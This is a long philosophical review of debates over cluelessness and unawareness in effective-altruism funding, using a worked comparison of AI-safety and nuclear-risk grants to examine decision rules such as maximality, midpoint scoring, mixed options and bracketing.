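DiGiovanni's case compares AI control with doing nothing, but the funder is comparing two grants. In his ranges, the research could raise the probability of Rogue by half as much as it could lower it. Suppose the same holds for both grants, so that each could achieve anything from minus half its intended value to all of it. The results at *w* = 0.2, in millionths and again with illustrative figures, would be as follows.

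| | AI work | Nuclear work | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work as intended | 0.136 | 0.084 | AI |
| Both achieve half as much | 0.068 | 0.042 | AI |
| Both backfire by half | −0.068 | −0.042 | Nuclear |
| Only AI work backfires | −0.068 | 0.084 | Nuclear |

The ranking disappears even if unawareness changes both grants' effects by the same proportion, because the grant that would do more good if it worked would also do more harm if it backfired. If unawareness could shrink both effects proportionally but not reverse them, AI work would still rank higher.

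Unawareness need not favour nuclear work, even though AI is the less precedented danger. Suppose history let the funder rule out any backfire from the nuclear grant, so that it was worth 0.084 under every function. AI work would still range from −0.068 to 0.136, so neither grant would be better under every function. Nuclear work would be better than doing nothing, while AI work might not be, but as DiGiovanni points out, this gives no reason to choose nuclear work over AI work.

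Eighty years of deterrence, crises and treaties give the funder some evidence about what makes nuclear war less likely, but none about whether preventing one improves the whole future. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler 2026) lists several ways nuclear work could backfire even by the narrower standard of reducing existential risk. Rivals might see American non-proliferation efforts as preparation for regime change, and a US government that took nuclear risk more seriously might become more ready to retaliate. Nuclear work might also draw attention away from AI.

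Unawareness therefore probably widens the range more for AI work than for nuclear work, because fewer people have seen anything like AI work succeed or fail. For effects on the very distant future, unawareness affects both similarly. If a nuclear war ended civilisation on Earth, the result would fall under DiGiovanni's "Other", which he values at between −0.2 and 1.5, partly because aliens might settle the space that humans left empty. On those figures, it isn't clear that preventing the war would be good.

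### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

The most common reply is that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they don't affect the comparison. William MacAskill and Nate Soares have both said something like this. The reply extends Greaves's treatment of simple cluelessness to possibilities that nobody has described.

DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects is different from having reason to think they balance. Each newly discovered consideration is evidence about those not yet discovered, and it would be a coincidence if that evidence were exactly neutral. Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, took this as good news, because if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, with no clear way to combine them.

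In July 2026, a participant in *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, posted a more probing version of the objection on behalf of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. DiGiovanni accepts that the right credence in the case of Joyce's urn of paired coins is one half because of a known symmetry, and the question was why he doesn't treat the catch-all the same way. DiGiovanni answered that people can have general reasons, such as biases in what they notice, to doubt that unknown possibilities are symmetrical, even if they can't name any of those possibilities. The follow-up question was whether these biases justify a limited spread or an unlimited one.

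That follow-up matters most to the funder. DiGiovanni is right that exact cancellation needs an argument and that nobody has supplied one. But the funder needs only a limit on the imbalance, because AI work keeps its lead at *w* = 0.2 as long as the unknown effects can't favour nuclear work by more than 0.052 millionths. Showing that the unknown effects don't cancel exactly doesn't show that the imbalance could exceed that threshold.

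DiGiovanni's evidence for a large imbalance is the record of reversals. When a questioner in the session asked for the clearest example, he suggested campaigns against eating beef. Many people who care about animals thought these were clearly good until they realised that people might eat chicken or fish instead, which means many more animals per meal. He also counts early warnings about AI, which may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. The questioner replied that Bostrom had named that danger in 2011 and that people were discussing it by 2015, so those involved had misjudged a known risk. The questioner added that what effective altruists discuss now is mostly a more precise version of what they discussed in 2016. DiGiovanni thinks such cases still count, because people knew of the danger only in outline and so gave it too little weight. That is a fair answer,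 but it makes the record less alarming, because a funder can act on a danger already known in outline, for example by studying it before making a grant.

### Intuition, everyday decisions and where to draw the line

Lewis extends his argument from political forecasting to guesses about which grant does more good. He thinks these guesses only have to be slightly better than chance.

DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting records are weak evidence in favour of such guesses. But he also points to biases in which consequences people think of, and to explicit models, like his own, that give no clear answer. He thinks it is unclear how to combine all this evidence, and that a slight intuition in favour of one option doesn't settle the comparison. The small-improvement test supports that last point. The forecasts in Friedman's study also concerned the near future, and nobody has tested anyone's intuitions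 about the total effects of a grant. Lewis's reply works for the steps a forecaster could be scored on, such as whether states will adopt a safeguard by 2030, but DiGiovanni has the stronger argument about everything after that.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions also involve unawareness. People can't model all the consequences of taking a job or eating a sandwich, yet nobody thinks this leaves them clueless about what to eat. DiGiovanni answers that unawareness comes in degrees. He says it prevents a comparison between options only when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that someone choosing lunch for their own sake understands food well enough to avoid this. This answers the sandwich example, but whether people are clueless in real decisions about the impartial good then depends on how severe their unawareness is.

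Buhler explores that scale in a short story about a train to "Arbitraryland", where people's impartial preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones. At the first stop, the traveller can press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. At later stops, the traveller has to decide whether to stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone, then whether to stop an American first strike on Russia, and later whether to lobby the US government about nuclear risk. Building a movement for AI safety comes after all the nuclear stops. Someone who would refuse to press the button, on the assumption that extinction is bad, already rejects the claim that no possible choice can be justified impartially. DiGiovanni defends only the claim that none of the choices people actually face can be justified that way.

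The woman who guides the traveller gets off before the first realistic stop but can't say exactly where the border is. Buhler doesn't claim to have found a realistic choice that is safely before the border, and offers the story as a way to look for one. The vague border doesn't refute DiGiovanni, just as some people are tall even though there is no exact height at which people become tall. But it means he needs an argument about each kind of decision, and he has worked through only one in detail. The order of the stops also suggests that a funder who gets off somewhere in the middle could trust some judgements about nuclear work but none about AI.

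### Verdicts more certain than the premises

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, compares the argument to radical scepticism. Nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that the external world exists, but people reasonably trust that belief more than the sceptic's premises. In the same way, he is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be expected to make the world worse, impartially considered, than he is that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He also distinguishes hard questions from hopeless ones. Someone who can't yet tell which grant is better may still find out, whereas the cluelessness he rejects would mean that no realistic investigation could help. (In the July session, DiGiovanni said that enough information and theory could end cluelessness in principle, though he thinks the bar is very high.)

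A commenter asked Chappell to imagine "Anti-Richard", who thinks a nuclear war would be good overall, and then asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over his. Anti-Richard's reason might be that the survivors would be wiser, or that aliens with better values would inherit the galaxy. Chappell replied that one can ask the same about any philosophical question, including whether the past is a guide to the future, and that at some point people have to judge the claims themselves. The commenter answered that we have more reason to trust some judgements than others. People who misjudged the danger of cliffs died, which is a reason to trust common sense about cliffs, but nothing has weeded out mistakes about consequences that run until the end of time.

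DiGiovanni answers that nobody directly perceives that one action has better total consequences than another. We infer it from judgements about the consequences, and it is only as reliable as they are. Much of our certainty about nuclear war might also come from the hundreds of millions of people it would kill, which would make starting one monstrous whatever happened later.

Chappell's reply is strongest against the claim that no two actions are comparable, since a single convincing counterexample refutes that claim. It helps much less with the funder's choice, because few people are nearly as sure about how AI work compares with nuclear work as they are about starting a war. Chappell also proposes a general principle that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to turn out well in the long run. But both grants look good in the short run, and the principle doesn't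 determine how much weight to give a small difference between them.

### Ignoring the argument

DiGiovanni argues that a funder could lose something by acting as though the argument were wrong. Even if no choice is impartially worse than any other, as the argument implies, other values might favour a different choice. He also asks which policy "ignoring" the argument means, since a funder who sets aside every effect that is hard to foresee would fund malaria nets, while one who makes a best guess about everything would act on elaborate theories about the far future.

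Toby Crisford, in an essay listed under EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), tries to make the policy more specific. He proposes starting from the assumption that any two available actions usually differ little in value, on the scale of what one individual might experience. Solid evidence, such as trials of malaria nets, can shift that assumption a long way, but a speculative argument that could easily have come out the other way hardly shifts it. He compares this to fitting a curve to scattered points, where statisticians prefer methods that keep the curve from changing wildly with every new point. He admits he can't show the assumption is true, but defends it because it makes decisions possible.

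Crisford's answer to the question of what to ignore weakens the case for both of the funder's causes. At *w* = 0.2, the AI grant is worth 0.136 millionths of the probability of avoiding catastrophe, or more than a thousand lives even if only people alive today count. Under Crisford's assumption, a benefit that large is wildly improbable before any evidence is considered, and the evidence for it is the speculative kind that he would mostly disregard. The same is true of the nuclear grant.

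The simpler version of the wager works better in the funder's case. Suppose that *w* is at least 0.2 and that the two grants are equally acceptable by every other standard the funder cares about. If the unawareness argument fails and the known side effects are small, AI work is better. If the argument succeeds, there is no reason against AI work. A funder who isn't sure whether it succeeds can therefore choose AI work without giving anything up. DiGiovanni's objection still applies to anyone whose other values favour nuclear work or spending the money closer to home.

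### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, invited critiques of the argument in June 2026 and devoted the week of 17–23 August to them. Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself judged the 76 essays it received. Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize for an essay on third options and lotteries. Magnus Vinding shared second place for a proposal to treat justification as a matter of degree. The other second-place essay defended a form of bracketing, or setting aside the effects one is clueless about.

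The judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but said that their minds "have not been significantly changed". They withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, which the organisers have left open for later entries. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. DiGiovanni was judging replies to his own work, and he credits Clifton with the key points in his case for very wide sets. Mogensen had argued since 2019 that maximality leaves donors clueless. They knew the argument well enough to spot a bad objection, but the panel had no committed defender of precise credences, who might have been easier to convince.

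## Rules that rank where maximality does not

DiGiovanni's argument depends on both wide credal sets and ranking options by maximality. A funder who accepts his credal sets could still resist his conclusion by using another decision rule, as several critics did in 2026.

### One dissenting function

Suppose the funder's evidence puts *w*, the weight on fast AI progress, between 0.12 and 1. AI work's lead over nuclear work is 0.66*w* − 0.08, so it ranges from −0.0008 to +0.58. The most the funder could gain by choosing AI work is more than 700 times the most they could lose, but maximality does not rank the two options. If the range began at 0.13 instead, the smallest lead would be +0.0058 and maximality would require AI work. The verdict changes with a shift of 0.01 in where the range starts, and defenders of credal sets admit that nobody can place its limits that exactly.

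Magnus Vinding builds on this complaint in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which placed joint second in the EA Forum's competition (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). In his starkest case, a group of people will be tortured for life unless someone intervenes. The expected effect of intervening ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, but it would require intervening if a trivial piece of evidence changed the worst case from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing one. Vinding finds it implausible that the strong case for intervening counts for nothing before that evidence arrives and is decisive afterwards. Mogensen prefers maximality on balance, but he and David Thorstad acknowledged in 2022 that such rules seem to give single probability functions too much power.

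Maximality also ignores most of the information in the set. In DiGiovanni's example, someone's credence that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65. This range favours the pause, since it would take stronger evidence to bring the whole range below one half than to bring it above. But if success and failure matter equally, maximality gives the same verdict for this person as for someone whose range is 0.01 to 0.99.

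One proposed repair, "trimmed maximality", ignores a small margin at the edge of the set. It would rank AI work first in the example with a range from 0.12 to 1, but it would not help with a range from 0 to 1, because nuclear work is better on the lowest 12% of that range, which is too much to count as a small margin. Trimming also moves the sharp boundary without removing it. If the margin is 0.01, the verdict changes when the range begins at about 0.111 instead of 0.121, and the funder can't set the lower limit any more precisely near 0.111 than near 0.121.

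### Whether functions can outvote each other

A commenter on Vinding's essay objected to describing these cases as one dissenter blocking a large majority, on the grounds that there is no majority. Each function in the set is one way of completing evidence that doesn't settle the matter, and the set includes no weights for them. The funder should have left out any functions that were less plausible than others, so those that remain are the ones it could not rank.

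Vinding replied that people can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if they could distinguish only those two grades. Some theories allow more grades. One that Elga describes, proposed by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin in 1982, assigns each function a degree of "epistemic reliability". The decision-maker keeps the functions that are reliable enough and picks the option with the highest minimum expected value across them. If only functions with *w* of at least 0.2 are reliable enough, the funder picks AI work, whose lowest value is 0.136. If every function with *w* from 0 to 1 is reliable enough, the funder picks resilience work, whose lowest value is 0.05.

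A funder who can grade the functions in this way has information that a plain credal set leaves out, and should use it. Without that information, counting functions won't recover the grades. But the commenter's reply is less effective against the torture case, where the complaint is also that a nanosecond is a tiny loss compared with a lifetime, however many functions predict it.

### Scoring options by their midpoints

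Vinding's alternative takes size into account. He thinks one option can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree, and he gives an example of a formula for measuring that degree, though he doesn't claim it is the best one.

He begins by comparing an option with doing nothing, which is worth 0. If the option's expected value ranges from negative to positive, its score is the midpoint of that range divided by half the range's width. A range from −1 to 3 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 2, so the score is 0.5. The score is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if the whole range is below it. A grant that certainly does 0.01 units of good, with side effects anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1, scores 0.1. If the side effects could be ten times as large, it would score 0.01. Uncertainty about the long run therefore weakens the case for the grant gradually but does not eliminate it.

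To compare two options, he first checks whether one has the higher expected value under every function. If so, it is fully preferred, as under maximality. Otherwise the score for A over B is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B).

In the full example, with *w* anywhere from 0 to 1, the grants have these ranges:

| | Range | Midpoint | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
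| AI work | 0.02 to 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear work | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Resilience work | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The score for AI work over nuclear work is 0.25 ÷ 0.33, or 0.76. AI work scores 0.90 against resilience work, and nuclear work scores 0.25 against it. The order is therefore AI, nuclear, resilience, and it can never be circular because it follows the midpoints. Vinding suggests using the score of 0.76 to decide how heavily to back the favoured option and how much effort to put into finding out more. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI work is better.

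Unlike maximality, the score responds to small improvements. If nuclear work became 10% more effective, AI work's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.73. Nuclear work would match AI work's score if it became about five times as effective, but maximality would not require the funder to choose it until it became more than 30 times as effective.

The formula's main weakness is that it uses each option's range separately. In the earlier variant where AI risk and nuclear risk are high together or low together, nuclear work is never better than AI work. In the full example, nuclear work is five times as good as AI work under *p*₂. AI work still scores 0.76 in both cases because the ranges are the same.

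### Adding the same background to both options

Clifton, who helped judge the competition, objected that the score can change sign when the same background consequences are added to both options. Vinding worked through an example with four functions, here called *q*₁ to *q*₄.

| | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | *q*₃ | *q*₄ | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
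| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

At first A is favoured, with a score of 0.5. With the background included, B is favoured by the same amount, although the difference between A and B under each function is unchanged. Only the ends of the ranges have moved, because different functions now produce the highest and lowest values.

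Vinding doesn't think this is clearly a fault. He agrees that the background couldn't change which outcome is better once everyone knows what happened. But he says that beforehand one might reasonably care about the range of total value each option could produce, and the background affects those ranges differently. He adds that the sign can change only where maximality gives no ranking.

That answer is a problem for a funder who cares about the difference a grant makes. In the earlier example of public attention, either grant could raise or lower the probability of avoiding catastrophe by up to 10 millionths, without changing the difference between them. Including that shared effect widens both ranges so much that AI work's score falls from 0.76 to 0.01. AI work still ranks higher in this example, but a funder who used the score to decide how strongly to back it would now barely favour it.

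Clifton would instead compare two options by the midpoint of the range of differences between them. AI work's lead over nuclear work runs from −0.08 to +0.58, so the midpoint is +0.25, whatever background effects the two share. But this rule can produce cycles. Suppose three options are worth (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) under three probability functions. The differences between the first option and the second are 2, −1 and −1, with a midpoint of +0.5, so the first beats the second. By the same calculation, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The three grants in the running example don't form a cycle, so Clifton's rule puts AI work first and avoids the problem of shared effects.

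### Midpoints as vague as the edges

DiGiovanni has a more general worry. When he tries to weigh all the consequences of two actions, he sees no reason to think the best case is either further from zero or closer to it than the worst case. If the ends of the range are that vague, the midpoint is vague too, and the score may not have a clear sign.

In the earlier example, where grants might backfire by up to half their intended value, the midpoint of the range at *w* = 0.2 is 0.034 for AI work and 0.021 for nuclear work. The score favours AI work, but only by 0.08. If AI work could backfire by 70% of its intended value instead of half, its midpoint would drop to about 0.020 and nuclear work would be ahead. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes a worst case of 50% from one of 70%.

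Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unclear, but expects far fewer than under maximality. He also thinks the arguments for some strategies, such as research that improves our estimates, are plainly stronger than the arguments against them. DiGiovanni is not persuaded, because such strategies could also have large side effects that nobody understands.

Elga objects that betting at the midpoint sets an exact price on inexact evidence. The objection fits this example closely because the midpoint of each grant's range is its value at *w* = 0.5, so Vinding's order is the one a funder with a precise credence of one half would use. Vinding defends the midpoint because it minimises the largest possible error, and argues that a slightly arbitrary ranking is better than maximality's abrupt jumps. These are reasonable arguments for using the midpoint to make decisions. They give weaker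 support to the claim that AI work is the better grant in expectation, since using the midpoint does not make the evidence any more informative.

### Options that are best under no function

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley (2026) accepts credal sets and unanimity but argues that they still justify some preferences. Thornley starts with someone who is almost completely clueless about a claim X. Their credence in X could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. They can choose an action that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 if X is false, or one that saves a single life for certain.

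Saving one life is not the best option under any probability function, since one of the bets always saves at least 50 lives in expectation. But it beats the bet on X when X is very unlikely, and the bet against X when X is very likely. A coin toss between the two bets beats saving one life under every probability function, because the toss saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X.

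Thornley uses three principles to turn this into an argument about justified preferences. The principles refer to DiGiovanni's idealised self, who could add up all the consequences of each option.

- Dissent: if some function in the set gives B a higher expected value than A, you can't expect your idealised self to favour A over B.
- Unanimity: if every function gives A a higher expected value than B, you can expect your idealised self to favour A.
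- Justification: if you can expect your idealised self to favour A over B, you are justified in preferring A.

Suppose an option is neither best nor joint best under any function. By the theorem described earlier, some mixed option beats it under every function. Unanimity then lets you expect your idealised self to favour the mixed option, and Justification lets you prefer it. So if even one available option is like this, some impartial preferences are justified, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion.

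If an option is uniquely best under at least one function, every rival does worse under that function. So does every mixture that includes a rival, because its expected value is an average that includes at least one lower figure. Dissent then implies that you can't expect your idealised self to favour any of these alternatives, so by DiGiovanni's normative premise you aren't justified in preferring a rival.

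Thornley draws a partial rule from these results. On grounds of impartial good, it is wrong to choose an option that isn't best under any function, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best under at least one. The rule doesn't cover options that are tied for best under some function but never uniquely best.

Resilience work, at 0.05, is never best, and a split of 25% to AI work and 75% to nuclear work beats it under every function, so the rule excludes it. AI work is uniquely best when *w* is above 0.121 and nuclear work when *w* is below 0.121, so the funder may choose either. The rule does not cover the 25/75 split, because the split ties for best at *w* = 0.121 but is never uniquely best. Thornley's argument therefore refutes the claim that no impartial preference is justified, but it doesn't rank AI work against nuclear work.

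### Finding the options to rule out

In real choices, we don't have a list of functions to check, so Thornley proposed a test that compares an option with slight variations of it. It seems that ideal reflection on your present evidence could lead you to think a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01 only if you came to believe that something special happens at exactly $5. Thornley concluded that the $5 donation is not best according to any of the functions.

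A commenter pointed out that an option can fail to beat both its neighbours without losing to either, since all three donations might be equally good. Thornley agreed, and accepted that the test doesn't work for ruling options out. With the grants, for example, the 25/75 split never beats both the 24/76 and 26/74 splits, because moving money from one cause to the other changes the value at a constant rate. The test would exclude the 25/75 split, yet all the splits tie at *w* = 0.121 and no mixture beats this one under every function. Thornley now asks whether reflection could lead you to judge an option at least joint best. He still thinks it couldn't for the $5 donation, but admits that this is much harder to check.

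Another worry is that the reasoning excludes too much. If it rules out giving $5 to Make-A-Wish, it might rule out every other amount for every other charity. Thornley answers that extreme options often survive. Giving away all your money can be compared with giving slightly less, but you can't give more. Even so, you could give it all a millisecond earlier or later, and reflection is unlikely to single out one millisecond. Thornley thinks mistakes that small are unavoidable for limited minds and easier to forgive. Clifton doubts that anyone can tell which real options are best somewhere, because they can be varied in so many ways. The funder mostly avoids this problem by choosing from a short list of grants, but would face all of it if the list had to include everything the money could buy.

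A mixture can also be too complicated to find. One commenter thought you may choose an option that isn't best under any probability function in the set, if you don't have the better mixture in mind. Thornley asked him to imagine remembering that a third option beats B, but not which option it is. Choosing B would still seem wrong. The commenter shared the intuition but wasn't sure he could trust it, because a rule for choosing normally compares only options a person can choose.

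### Coins and weak support

Clifton also dislikes having to prefer a mixture to an option when neither part of the mixture alone is preferable to that option. Suppose the funder can't split the money and prefers a lottery between AI work and nuclear work to resilience work. Once they learn which grant the lottery selected, they no longer prefer that grant to resilience work.

Thornley replied that fairness can justify a similar pattern. If you can help either Amy or Bobby, you might prefer tossing a coin to helping Bobby, even though you don't prefer helping Amy to helping Bobby. He also pointed out that his rule never requires anyone to randomise, since a mixed option is never uniquely best. A funder who divides the budget avoids the problem, because there is no random draw after which the preference could disappear.

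Thornley himself points out an odder result. Suppose one bet is worth 1,000 if X is true, another is worth 1,000 if X is false, and a third option is worth 10 for certain. A coin toss between the bets is worth 500 under every function. Now add an option worth 9, which is clearly worse than the 10. A lottery with a 99% chance of the 9 and a 1% chance of the coin toss is worth 8.91 + 5, or 13.91, so unanimity requires the person to prefer it to the 10, even though it will almost certainly give them the 9. This is less troubling than it sounds, because an ordinary raffle with a large enough prize has the same structure. Unlike in an ordinary raffle, though, the person can't rank either bet against the 10.

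Clifton suggested avoiding such preferences by enlarging the credal set until the person no longer prefers the lottery before the draw either. This would require adding probability functions that make X almost certainly false if the coin lands heads. Thornley objected that no amount of reflection would lead anyone to think a fair coin was connected to X in that way. Clifton answered that the extra functions needn't represent beliefs and might only describe a consistent pattern of choice.

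Clifton's strongest objection is that an option needs little support to be uniquely best under some probability function. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function but terrible under another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton doesn't want such weak support to override other moral views. He thinks an action that common-sense morality strongly favours should at least be permissible, even if it isn't best for impartial good under any function. Thornley agrees. His rule covers only impartial consequences, and people can weigh its verdicts against other moral considerations, just as most would refuse to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. That concession matters less to a funder who has no other moral reason to favour resilience work.

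Wider sets also make the rule less useful, because the more the functions differ, the more options are uniquely best on at least one of them. If the set included a function on which both catastrophe grants backfire, resilience work would be uniquely best on that function, and the rule would permit it.

### The number one would name if forced

Thornley would choose the surviving option that is best under the probabilities he would give if forced to state some. Michael Dickens goes further and rejects credal sets. He thinks people should act as though they had precise probabilities, either by stating them or by assuming they could state them after enough thought.

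Dickens argues that people can have good reasons they cannot explain. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, so a judgement about a grant might also be sound without a formal defence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians learn from proofs and counterexamples which hunches were right, while nobody has had such feedback on the total consequences of a grant. As described earlier, the record of political forecasting provides some feedback over shorter horizons.

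He also imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of objects. He has weak, conflicting reasons to think either is heavier, and he treats the piles as balanced in expectation. Alice then shows him a pebble from the left pile. He concludes that the left pile is probably still heavier, since an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the larger pile. A commenter replied that the draw is strong enough evidence to settle the question by itself. A fairer test would be a breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Someone who bets on the pile that gained dust assumes that the earlier reasons balanced exactly, which DiGiovanni denies.

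DiGiovanni accepts that a forced answer may be better than any other precise answer, but he doesn't think this makes it better than an imprecise one. A person can treat their hunch as evidence without narrowing their credence to a single number.

Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, discusses "Ideal Reflection", a principle that might justify using one number. Under this principle, a person's beliefs should match what they expect an ideal version of themselves to believe. If the funder expected their ideal self's value of *w* to average 0.5, they would have a reason to use 0.5. But calculating that average requires assigning weights to the ideal self's possible conclusions, and Thornley agrees with DiGiovanni that a truly clueless person would have to choose those weights arbitrarily.

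Others defend best guesses by their results. *The Learning Trap* (2026) simulates agents with precise and imprecise probabilities to test whether acting on best guesses works better. One reply to the essay was that exploring unfamiliar options helps only if there is enough time to use what one learns, and nobody knows how much time there is. DiGiovanni had already made a broader objection to such tests: someone has to choose the problems the agents face, and deciding which problems resemble the real one requires the beliefs in dispute.

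In the running example, suppose a funder would say *w* = 0.5 if forced to give a number. That values AI work at 0.31 and nuclear work at 0.06, so the funder should choose AI work. Any answer above 0.121 gives the same result, so even a careless one would probably be high enough. If the funder says 0.5 only because the example has two scenarios, dividing the future into eight equally likely scenarios, with fast progress in only one, would still give 0.125. Nine scenarios would bring the figure below the threshold.

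The funder would also have to guess how likely the grants are to backfire. Suppose that each grant either works as intended or does half as much harm as it was meant to do good, and that the two succeed or fail together. If the probability of failure is *q*, each grant is worth 1 − 1.5*q* times its intended value. AI work remains better if *q* is below two thirds. Above that, both grants do harm on average, and AI work does more harm.

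## Acting without a ranking

A funder who cannot rank AI work against nuclear work still has to decide what to do with the money. They can leave some consequences out of the comparison, divide the budget, pay for research, or choose on grounds other than the impartial good.

### Leaving out the consequences one is clueless about

Many people respond to cluelessness by judging an action on the effects they can foresee. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this habit into a decision rule called bracketing. The rule divides the consequences of two options among "beneficiaries", usually people, and sets aside any beneficiaries for whom the credal set doesn't rank the options.

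Kollin and colleagues give the example of a donor choosing between funding malaria nets and granting a sick child's wish. The nets are worth 10 to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 otherwise. Suppose the probability of running out is 0.3 if the donor funds the wish, and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 if the donor funds the nets. (They start the second range at 0.3, but then the nets could never be better than the wish for future generations, so there would be no cluelessness to set aside.) The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 45 for the nets, so maximality permits either. Bracketing leaves out future generations and favors the nets, because 10 is more than 1.

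The rule has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom the options are unranked, and adds up the value for the rest. Top-down bracketing considers each group whose combined value ranks the options but would no longer do so if anyone else were added. On this version, one option is preferable to another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. The two versions agree about the nets but disagree about the following case, where the probability of an event E could be anything from 0 to 1.

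| | Option A, if E | Option A, if not E | Option B, if E | Option B, if not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cara | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **20** | **20** |

Ann is better off under A. Ben is better off under A only if E has a probability above two thirds, and Cara only if it is below one third, so bottom-up bracketing drops them both and chooses A. But B produces 20 units in total and A only 11, whether or not E happens. Top-down bracketing keeps all three people because the options can be ranked by their total, so it chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

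An essay in the EA Forum's 2026 competition, published under the name Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version. Ann has a complaint if we choose B, while Ben and Cara, given what we know, have no complaint either way. The essay argues that if altruistic reasons come from individual people, we should compare each person's prospects under the options before adding anything up. Its supporting example is an endless line of people, one at every whole-number level of welfare. Making each of them 100 units better off is obviously an improvement, but it leaves the list of welfare levels unchanged, so only a person-by-person comparison shows the improvement.

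Mogensen, who helped judge the competition, was not sure that the argument works even for Ann. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 under B. Choosing A is certain to leave Twiggy 20 units worse off, so Twiggy has a complaint too. Another difficulty is that we are often as clueless about the rest of a person's life as about the far future. A cut foot might teach someone to wear shoes and so spare them a worse injury. If we therefore can't say whether the cut makes their life as a whole better or worse, bottom-up bracketing ignores it and may favour giving a stranger a snack over preventing the cut. The essay's author is open to bracketing moments of a life instead of whole people.

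Both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle because they leave out different people in different comparisons. Kollin and colleagues give a case with two people in which *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* when only the first person's interests count, but *c* beats *a* when both people's interests count. They reply that bracketing guides choice and needn't describe which option is better, and that a suitable rule can permit all three options in such a circle.

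Whether top-down bracketing gives a ranking can depend on what we count as beneficiaries. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, points out that many future people will exist only if we take a particular action. If we count people, the happy people who would exist only after an AI grant could belong to one large group that favours AI work, and those who would exist only after a nuclear grant to another that favours nuclear work. Top-down bracketing then gives no ranking. Counting regions of space and time instead avoids the conflict. Regions don't seem to matter morally, but Clifton is open to the idea that they are still the best available choice.

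### Counting only people alive now

Suppose the funder brackets out future generations and counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. The running example left out nuclear wars from which civilisation recovers, but under this count a war that kills a billion people matters an eighth as much as extinction, and it is much more likely.

Suppose the probability of such a war is 4% under *p*₁ and 8% under *p*₂, in addition to the existential risks in the example. Suppose also that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, and that the nuclear grant removes ten millionths of each nuclear risk. The table gives the expected number of lives each grant saves.

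| | *p*₁ | *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 4,800 | 160 |
| Nuclear work, counting extinction only | 160 | 800 |
| Nuclear work, counting both kinds of war | 560 | 1,600 |

Comparing the two grants by lives saved raises the weight on fast AI progress, *w*, at which they tie from 0.121 to 0.254. A funder whose lowest value of *w* was 0.2 had to choose AI work when only existential catastrophes counted. But nuclear work saves more lives at *w* = 0.2 (1,392 against 1,088), so the funder can no longer rank the two grants. If half of all AI catastrophes were takeovers that killed nobody, the tie would move to *w* = 0.452.

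The funder would also need probabilities for a shorter period. Most adults alive today will be dead by 2090, so a catastrophe in that year would kill few of the people who count here. Published estimates for 2100 are therefore too high for this purpose, especially for whichever risk is likely to come later.

Bracketing does help a funder whose lowest *w* is, say, 0.3. AI work then saves more of the people alive now under every function, and the funder can rank the grants despite doubts about the 23rd century. But the grants are unranked even for people alive now if *w* could be anything from 0 to 1, or if either grant might backfire soon. Kollin and colleagues repeat Friederich's warning that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, which would harm the living as well as the unborn. They think bracketing generally favours work with near-term benefits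 over attempts to steer the far future. If malaria nets are also available, a funder who adopts the rule might support neither AI work nor nuclear work.

### Bracketing moral views

*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies the same method to conflicts between moral views. Someone unsure which view is right might average how strongly each view favours an option, weighted by their confidence in that view. If one of the views is impartial consequentialism with a wide credal set, its range of expected values can be so large that the average is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. The person then can't even conclude that they shouldn't kick a puppy, since the kick might affect human extinction through some unlikely chain of events.

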